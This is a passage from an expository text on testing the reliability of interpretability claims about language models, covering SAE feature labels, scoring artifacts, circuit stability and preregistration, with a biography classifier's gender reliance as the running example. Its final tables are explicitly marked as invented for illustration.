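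A label with such errors can still get a high simulation score because the simulations used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows only if a random passage contains "2001", which is rare. They avoided this problem by writing test sentences based on the label.

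### High scores without reading the label

A test can also contain clues to the right answers that have nothing to do with the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such clues in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The tests covered 500 features of GPT-2 small, and each test had 20 correctly marked passages and five incorrectly marked ones.

The number of marks was the clue. In the correct passages, the software marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In each incorrect passage, it marked a number of tokens equal to the average number with any activation in the correct passages, rounded up. Every incorrect passage in a test therefore had the same number of marks, usually more than the correct passages had. Incorrect passages averaged 3.6 marks and correct ones 1.9.

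Chen tried a rule that accepts a passage if its number of marks differs from the number on the incorrect passages. The rule uses neither the label nor the text, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the tests. This comparison favours the rule somewhat, because Chen supplied the number of marks on the incorrect passages. A version that used only the unlabelled passages of each test scored 0.905. On another 500 features, this version scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On a small set of tests for Gemma, the difference between them was too uncertain to show which was more accurate.

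The language models do not seem to have used the clue. They accepted correct passages about equally often whether or not these had the same number of marks as the incorrect ones. Chen also rebuilt the tests so that the marks did not reveal the answer, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. Chen could rerun only one of the original scorers, a Llama model, and its score changed by only 0.001. The original scores may therefore reflect the labels, but a score of 0.838 alone is not enough to show this, because a rule that ignores the label scores higher.

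A more direct check is to give the scorer the wrong labels. Chen ran simulation tests on 49 features using passages cut from web text at random points, so that a token's position gave no clue to its activation. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The average correlation between its predictions and the actual activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The real labels therefore carry information about when the features are active, though the correlations are modest.

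Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best score, S, that any label-free rule from a list fixed in advance achieves on the same items. A score counts as evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > S, and score with a shuffled label ≤ S

The rule is a limited test of claims about gender because a shuffled label usually comes from an unrelated feature. For example, "female pronouns" might only have to beat "dates in legal documents". Beating it would show that "female pronouns" fits the feature better than an unrelated label, but not that it fits better than "women's names". A researcher could make the control stricter by swapping labels only among features that seem to concern gender.

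Chen did not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Across the 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new passages had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test planned in advance did not show that the clues had changed the order. The test may have been too weak to detect a change. When Chen planted a clue in half of a set of 43 features, the test detected no effect in any of 200 trials. Chen also rescored a published comparison of two Gemma SAEs without the counting clue, and the gap between them barely changed.

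### Labels for untrained models

Even when a label correctly describes a feature's activity, the model may not have learned anything about the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models with random weights. The first version randomised every weight, the second kept the trained word embeddings, and the third was the model as it was before training. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing.

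Scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, including Pythia-70M, the model used for the biography classifier. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, and fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

This control suggests why random models do so well. Even with random weights, *she* enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, so an SAE can learn a feature that is active on *she*. The label "she" would be correct and could pass all three tests, even though the network had learned nothing about gender. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, while features of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

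A high score for "she" is therefore weak evidence that training produced a representation of gender. A feature that responds equally to *she*, *Mary*, *sister* and *née* would be stronger evidence, because these words have little in common in an untrained network.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but fixed part of the SAE at random values, either the features' directions or the weights that determine when features are active, and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic tests of their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

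These results are weaker evidence against labels than they may appear. Detection and fuzzing test only whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and an SAE with fixed random directions can still learn when to activate its features. In the milder version, the features may also have moved a long way towards meaningful directions, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. The experiment does show that a good label score is little evidence that the language model uses the feature's direction.

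### Repeating the test

Researchers rarely repeat a label test with different passages or a different labeller. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one setting at a time for features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open model, and measured how well each feature kept its score. Their measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

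A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the setting changes, and a value near 0 means that their scores are mostly due to chance. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
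| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores depended heavily on which passages were sampled and hardly at all on wording. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The ten best-labelled gender features from one run might therefore be mostly different from the ten best in the next.

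Some of the variation in scores between sources of text may be real. For example, a feature for *née* could be easy to predict in biographies and nearly absent from program code. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing. A low ICC can also arise when all the features have similar scores, because the ICC depends on how much scores vary between features.

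The average score over all features changed much less than the individual scores, and the labels stayed similar even when the scores changed, so neither the average nor the similarity of the labels reveals the problem. On Pythia, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the test on several draws, and to be cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They used one scorer and one layer of each model, so scores may be more or less stable in other set-ups.

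Repeating a test does not reveal the clues that Chen found. If every run marks too many tokens in the incorrect passages, the scores can be stable and still be little evidence of whether the labels are right.

### Ten features called "she"

An accurate label with a stable score may still fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed the labels that Marks and colleagues had published for 722 features of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found only 235 different labels. Ten features had the label "she" and nine had "he", with each group in a single component of a single layer.

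McCann measures how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to:

information = log₂ N − Σ (n / N) log₂ n

N is the number of features, n is the number that share a given label, and the sum runs over the different labels. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, or 70%, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features. The label "she" leaves a choice among ten.

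The 70% figure applies only to this set of features, most of which come from work on grammar. The SAEs for Pythia contain about half a million features, so identifying one of them takes about 19 bits. A label from a vocabulary of 235 can supply at most 7.9 bits.

Shared labels are sometimes harmless. For example, a researcher who wants to remove gender from the biography classifier can ablate every feature labelled "she" without knowing how they differ. But the claim that a model encodes gender in "the *she* feature" is ambiguous when ten features have that label.

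McCann suggests two corrections. The first divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would cut a perfect score for "she" to 0.1 even if the label were true of all ten features. The second, discrimination scoring, compares a feature with its closest neighbours, the features most often active on the same texts. The scorer is given one text that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and must use the label to tell them apart. If "she" fits both features equally well, the scorer should succeed about half the time. McCann has not yet run this test, but it would directly test whether a label separates pronouns from names.

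### Predicting what the feature does

The tests so far concern only when a feature is active. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons by swapping a neuron's activation between prompts. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt containing a different year should change the answer to match. They found no convincing evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels implied. They mostly intervened on one neuron or a few at a time, so other neurons carrying the same information may partly explain this result. The result does not show that the labels were wrong about when the neurons were active.

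Features can also have effects that are hard to guess from their activity. EleutherAI labelled the features from the original biography experiment and found one in Pythia's layer 4 that was active on punctuation and function words with no clear pattern. The words it promoted most were *her*, *she* and *herself*. "Promotes female pronouns" would be a good label but would probably fail detection, because the scorer would have to guess where Pythia is about to write such a pronoun. A better test would strengthen the feature and measure the change in the probability of *she* relative to *he*. This comparison would rule out a feature that promotes all pronouns.

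Such mismatches seem to be common. Liu and colleagues wrote separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes. Among 215 features of Gemma-2-2B for which both descriptions passed their tests, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%, though they were usually related. For example, one feature was active on words about tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Such a feature needs a two-part label, as would the earlier example that is active on *nurse* and promotes *she*.

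Researchers have tested effects on a larger scale through steering, where they strengthen a feature while the model writes and check whether the labelled concept appears in the text. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They compared how well a language model could predict the features' activity from their labels with how well the features steered. The steering score combined the presence of the concept, fluency and whether the text still followed the instructions.

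The researchers measured how well the two rankings of SAEs agreed using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was about 0.298. If no SAEs are tied, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association disappeared when the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token.

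The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it does not show how often an individual label predicts its feature's effect. But it does mean that someone choosing an SAE to control a model's use of gender should not rely on its label scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor selection and labelling of features explain much of the weak steering in earlier studies. They were responding mainly to AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done worse than simple alternatives. They labelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, rather than having a language model write the labels. For example, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely reached that share in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches.

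On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, although a written instruction to the model worked better. Part of the gain came from how the features were selected, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the only step that selected features by their effects made little difference, so for these features, a label that matched a feature's activity well was also a fairly good guide to its effects.

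The result covers only the best matches, mostly for popular topics, and Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Success with topics may not carry over to gender, because a feature for baseball can succeed by making the model write about baseball, while a feature for female pronouns has to change one kind of word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

### Ratings by people who cannot see the scores

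Most of these tests use a language model as the judge, so researchers also need to know whether people agree with it. Liu and colleagues had two researchers with experience of SAEs rate the descriptions of 40 features. Neither rater could see the automatic scores or the other's ratings.

Two raters each scored, from 1 to 5, how plausibly each description explained the link between what activates the feature and what the feature promotes. They agreed on whether the description was good enough (a rating of at least 4) for 37 of the 40 features. The automatic score matched the first rater's judgment on 38 features and the second's on 37.

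They agreed less on whether the two ends of a feature had the same meaning, a related meaning or no clear connection; they chose the same answer for 28 features. The 70.7% figure for features whose two ends differ depends on this kind of judgement, so it is probably less certain than it looks.

Hiding the scores removes one source of bias, but the raters still read a finished description before judging it. A fluent description can make weak evidence seem convincing to both of them. Their agreement shows that they judge the description the same way, but tests on new sentences are still needed to show that it is right.

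Human judgement and automatic scores can also conflict. Parkhamchuk and Payne had experienced researchers study 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, using test prompts and steering as well as the passages. The researchers' labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for labels from EleutherAI's automatic method. For one feature, the automatic label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

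Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels were better but contained qualifications that confused the scorer, a small Claude model. The people who wrote them had tried to cover weak activations, which make up more than 98% of all activations and follow much messier patterns than the strongest ones. But they may have included exceptions that rarely matter, or got some exceptions wrong. Having people apply both labels to the same sentences would help show which explanation is right.

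## Testing whether the chosen components support the conclusion

Even a feature with a well-tested label may not support the conclusion. When a researcher ablates 55 features and a classifier stops using gender, ablating another 55 might have had the same effect, or a second search on similar text might have selected different features. To find out, the researcher has to compare the chosen features with other sets and repeat the search on similar text.

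### Six checks on a set of components

| Check | What the researcher does | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | ablates many random sets of the same size | some work about as well as the chosen set |
| Random subsets of the candidates | ablates random selections from the components that passed the cut-off | they work as well as the labelled selection |
| Every candidate | ablates the whole list | this works as well, so the labels added nothing |
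| Held-out examples | repeats the ablation on text that played no part in the selection | the effect shrinks sharply |
| Simple baseline | tries the cheapest method that could do the same job | it does as well |
| Abilities that should survive | tests what the ablation should have left alone | these abilities suffer too |

For the first check, the researcher ablates n random sets and counts how many, r, do at least as well as the chosen one. If the chosen set were itself just another random set, the probability of a count this low would be

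p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

If none of 100 random sets does as well as the chosen set, p is 1/101, or about 1%. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 75 circuits for a copying task, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets. The test was fairly easy to pass, though, because they drew the random connections from the whole model and didn't require them to link up. Random SAE features are also easy to beat, since most are rarely active. A harder test would compare the chosen features with random ones from the same layers that are active about as often.

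The second check is less informative when the selection includes most of the candidates. SHIFT ablated 55 of the 67 biography candidates, so a random 55 would be largely the same set and might do nearly as well even if the labels were accurate. Ablating only the 12 features that the judges kept would be more informative. If the labels are right, the classifier should lose evidence about profession and rely even more on gender. Ablating a random 12 should have a different effect, because about ten of them would be features that the judges rejected.

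The original experiment did not include the third check, which is to ablate all 67 candidates and retrain the head. If the retrained head could no longer recognise the professions, that would indicate that the labels had kept useful candidates from being ablated.

Testing on held-out examples guards against settings that worked by luck. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for each circuit with 1,050 examples, chose the cut-off with a separate 225 and measured the result on another 225. But if all the examples have the same sentence structure, a good result doesn't show that the circuit works on other structures.

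Deleting gendered words is the obvious baseline for the biography experiment, and it matched SHIFT at SHIFT's better layer. Removing stereotype neurons from Llama damaged its ability to handle factual gender, which such an edit should clearly protect. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several diagnostics and matched baselines on the same circuit, which makes it harder to report only the most favourable test.

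### Repeating the search

A set can pass all six checks and still be one of many that would. To test its stability, a researcher repeats the search on new samples of text and compares the results, usually with the Jaccard index:

J = (components in both sets) / (components in at least one set)

Suppose one search selects 60 features and another selects 50, with 40 in common. Together they contain 70 different features, so the Jaccard index is J = 40/70 ≈ 0.57.

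Whether a J of 0.57 is high depends on how many components the searches could choose from. Two random sets of sizes s₁ and s₂, drawn from N components, share about s₁ × s₂ / N components. If two judges each picked 55 of the same 67 candidates at random, they would share about 45, and J would be about 0.69. If they drew from the whole dictionary of half a million features, J would be close to zero. A difference in size between the lists also lowers J. If all 30 features on one list appear on another list of 60, J is only 0.5.

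Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, June 2026) distinguished three ways in which circuits or their scores vary. The first is resampling variance. To measure it, they drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 examples of each task, searched for a circuit with each sample, and calculated J for all six pairs of circuits. They did this for subject–verb agreement and two other tasks in four models.

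Some of the instability came from the scoring method. Where EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a component's activation by the average slope, Wu and colleagues multiply each slope by the change that occurs during that step:

score = Σₖ (slope at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

In their counterexample, an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the slope of the output is 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope, 2/3, by the total rise, 5/3, and gets 1.11, so it would rank this component above another with a true effect of 1. Circuits found with the new method on different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and usually more, with similar faithfulness.

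Variance from rephrasing was harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence structures fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. One test sentence began "The teachers the parent", which should continue with a singular verb. The full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but the wrong form was 0.22 more probable when the model ran with a circuit found on a sentence about senators who like television. That circuit shared only 12.6% of its connections with the test sentence's own circuit.

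Gender prompts could easily have the same problem. "The nurse said that" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" both lead to a pronoun, but a researcher should search for components on each separately before averaging over them, because the average may not describe the components used for either prompt.

The third kind, variation in faithfulness between individual sentences, is mostly harmless according to Wu and colleagues. They measure how far a circuit is from the full model with

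unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect)|

Suppose the full model's effect is 0.50 on one sentence and 0.01 on another, and the circuit is off by 0.02 on both. Dividing the error by the full model's effect gives an unfaithfulness of 0.04 on the first sentence and 2 on the second. A gender circuit could therefore score badly on a sentence about a librarian simply because the full model has little preference on that sentence.

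### Different circuits for *herself* and *himself*

Instability might only mean that a search is noisy. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (May 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues tried to show that a model really contains several circuits for the same task. In one of their nine tasks, which concerns gender, GPT-2 small has to give *herself* a higher probability than *himself* after "Margaret is describing".

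The search learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and replaces the rest with zeros. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They also ran 20 searches with the penalty and 20 without it. Within each set of 20, only the random starting point differed.

| Circuits for *herself* or *himself* | Accuracy | Connections in every circuit, as a share of all those used |
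|---|---|---|
| Two, no penalty | 97.3% and 97.3% | 21.0% |
| Two, with penalty | 96.0% and 95.3% | 6.2% |
| Twenty, no penalty | 94.7% on average | 21 of 4,758 (0.44%) |
| Twenty, with penalty | 94.4% on average | 15 of 5,791 (0.26%) |

When Chen and colleagues removed a circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 43% on average, slightly worse than guessing. A researcher who had found any one of these circuits could have reported that it was both sufficient and necessary for choosing the right gender.

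They conclude that circuits have no indispensable core, but their results don't rule one out. They describe overlaps such as 6.2% as close to chance, but the circuits in the 20 penalised searches averaged about 765 connections, and two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 1.2%. Fifteen connections appeared in all 20 circuits, where none would be expected by chance, and the number of shared connections stopped falling after the fourteenth search.

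Chen and colleagues tested such a core of shared connections in the task of choosing the right name. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, the search found accurate circuits without the three connections. Whether a connection is indispensable therefore depends on which sentences the task includes. The same test would be useful for the 15 shared connections for *herself* and *himself*.

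How much circuits overlap also depends on how much they have to reproduce. Using another search method on the name task, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. If many circuits can pass a test, the test may be too easy.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. There are far more ways to choose a few hundred connections than there are distinguishable outputs, so some very different choices must produce almost the same output. This shows that two circuits can match each other, but the paper concludes that they also match the full model only by adding an assumption that pruning changes the output little.

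Chen and colleagues also argue that these circuits, unlike backup heads, are alternatives that the normal model already uses. Their main test cannot establish this, because it runs each circuit with everything else set to zero. The search is also trained to produce the right answers, so it could assemble a circuit that the intact model hardly uses. Running the search on a model with random weights would help measure this risk.

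Given this result, the fact that these connections are enough does not mean that the model encodes gender only there. Switching to larger components doesn't solve the problem. The two penalised circuits for *herself* and *himself* shared 62% of their components, but they contained 63% and 76% of all components in the model, and two random sets of those sizes would share about 52%.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

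Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret low overlap differently. They tested whether models process rare and common words with different circuits. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the text. After A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the model has to produce D. They used four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixed group. They ran the ACDC search method three times per group on each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits.

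In all five models, circuits from the same group of words overlapped more than circuits from different groups, and the difference was statistically reliable. The average overlap was 79.5% within groups and 76.3% between groups in the smallest model, and 38.5% and 36.6% in the largest. This made the circuits look specialised at first, but repeating the search with new words from the same group changed the circuit much more than switching groups did.

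To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five groups. They then added those found for only one group and measured the improvement on every group:

transfer = (average improvement on the other groups) / (improvement on the group's own words)

Transfer is the accuracy gain on other words divided by the gain on the words used to find the connections. For example, if connections found using only rare words raised accuracy by 50 points on rare words and 48 points on other words, transfer would be 0.96. A value near 1 means the connections help with any word, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. Measured transfer ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Only 1 to 2% of the connections specific to one group appeared in all three searches for that group.

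In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal activations between groups also suggested that the model represents rare and common words interchangeably. The researchers call the misleading difference between the circuits "phantom specialization".

A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in these models, which makes the negative result more convincing. However, the result does not rule out specialisation in SAE features or at particular word positions, because they did not look for it there.

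They also found that a common shortcut hides the problem by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit during the test, including those the search rejected. Accuracy can then be up to 85 percentage points higher than with the chosen connections alone. A head may then seem to belong to a gender circuit because of connections outside the circuit.

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit with *sister* and another with *nurse*, and the two overlap by 40%. Before concluding that the model encodes factual and stereotypical gender in different places, the researcher would have to repeat each search to see how much two circuits for the same word overlap, and test each circuit on the other's sentences. Veloso and Schütze ran the second test and found that the circuits transferred well. A positive control for gender would be a small model trained to handle *sister* and *nurse*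 by separate routes.

Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both papers on multiple circuits report that connections recurring across searches account for much of what the circuits do. The papers are not fully independent, since Jingcheng Niu is an author of both. Their search methods also differ, as Chen and colleagues penalise overlap, while Bayat Makou and colleagues let it arise. For gender, both papers support describing a circuit as one sufficient set of connections and reporting which of them return when someone repeats the search.

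### Fixing the choices in advance

Each of these checks gives a researcher more results to choose from. Preregistration limits this choice because the researcher publishes the hypothesis, method and planned analysis before collecting the data, and reports any analysis added later as exploratory.

Vaccaro (2026) explains in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* why cheap experiments need preregistration. Psychologists also face many defensible choices, but recruiting new participants to try each one is expensive, whereas running a model again costs almost nothing, and readers of the paper don't see the failed attempts. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate, in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported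 anchoring, its absence or its reverse. The experiment did not involve circuits, but ablations are just as easy to repeat.

For a study of gender, the plan should specify the model version, SAE, prompts, output measure, cut-off, ablation method and judge's instructions. It should also state what result would count as failure and report any pilot runs that shaped these choices.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, applied this approach to SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy measures how much a space twists around a small loop. Richards predicted more of it in planes defined by two active features than in those defined by one active and one inactive feature. The plan set the smallest difference that would matter and allowed four verdicts: corroborated, falsified, inconclusive, and undefined where no fair comparison was possible. The prediction failed, as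 planes with two active features had less holonomy (log ratio −0.29, 95% interval −0.44 to −0.15).

The preregistration makes it hard to suspect that Richards searched for this result. The cause of the result is still unclear, because the study's design cannot separate the several causes Richards lists. The study also has a single independent author and covers one layer of one model.

A second case shows how a fixed threshold can stop being a meaningful test when the method changes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds for explaining a tiny transformer that checks brackets. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing a component. McCann planned to predict the effects with attribution patching, but this gave negative correlations in three of five models. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, whose predictions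 must equal the measured effects apart from small numerical errors, and the correlation rose above 0.9995.

McCann acknowledges that this pass is trivial, as are two of the other passes within a single model. The only substantive single-model test failed, with an error 1.74 times the limit. The disclosure is admirable, but a plan should specify the measure as well as the threshold, and the researcher should check beforehand that a wrong explanation could fail the test.

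As a further safeguard, the person who labels the features should not be the one who sees the ablation results. Otherwise, they might relabel a "nursing" feature as "women's biographies" after seeing that its removal helps. A colleague could shuffle the 67 biography candidates together with 67 features that fell below the cut-off, and hide their scores and layers. The labeller would decide which features to ablate and save a dated copy of those choices before someone else runs the ablations.

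The added features would show how often the labeller sees gender in features that barely affect the classifier. The labeller cannot be fully blinded, because anyone who reads enough passages about *she* and *he* will guess the topic.

### Eighteen analyses of one classifier

A plan for the biography classifier could combine these ideas. The plan below and all its results are invented for illustration. It varies three choices:

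- the cut-off for attribution scores is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2
- the replacement for an ablated feature is zero, its average over the training biographies, or its activation on another training biography drawn at random
- the judge is a person who cannot see the results, or a language model with fixed instructions

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses. The outcome is profession accuracy on male nurses and female professors. In the real experiment, this was 24.5% for the original classifier and 93.6% for one trained on balanced data. Under the plan, an ablation is successful if it closes at least half of this gap, which requires an accuracy of about 59%. The main analysis, chosen in advance, uses a cut-off of 0.1, mean ablation and the human judge.

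| Cut-off and judge | Zero | Mean | Another biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, person | 71% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.2, language model | 66% | 69% | 64% |
| 0.1, person | 84% | 86% | 81% |
| 0.1, language model | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| 0.05, person | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| 0.05, language model | 76% | 85% | 74% |

The researcher should report the main result, 86%, with the range of 64 to 89% and the median of 78.5%. It also helps to say which choice affects the result most. Averaged over the other choices, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the result by about 13 points. The best and worst ablation methods differ by about six points, and so do the judges.

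To test claims about location, the researcher repeats each analysis twice, once ablating only the selected embedding features and once only those from later layers. The invented results might look like this:

| Claim | Result | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The selected features together account for at least half of the gap | 64 to 89%; all 18 analyses pass | yes |
| The embedding features alone do so | 55 to 80%; 16 of 18 pass | mostly, with the two failures reported |
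| The embedding matters more than the later layers | difference of −12 to +15 points; positive in 11 of 18 | no |
| A feature for women's biographies in layer 3 is one of the locations | selected in 3 of 6 lists | no |

The last row has only six lists because the ablation method does not affect which features the judge selects. For the same reason, the 18 analyses are not independent confirmations. They also share one language model, one set of SAEs and one collection of biographies. To say more about Pythia, a researcher would have to repeat the plan with other SAEs and new text samples.

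These results would support the claim that features labelled as gendered account for most of this classifier's reliance on gender, and that those in the embedding are usually enough. They would not support naming any layer as the main location, even though 11 of the 18 analyses would have favoured the embedding.
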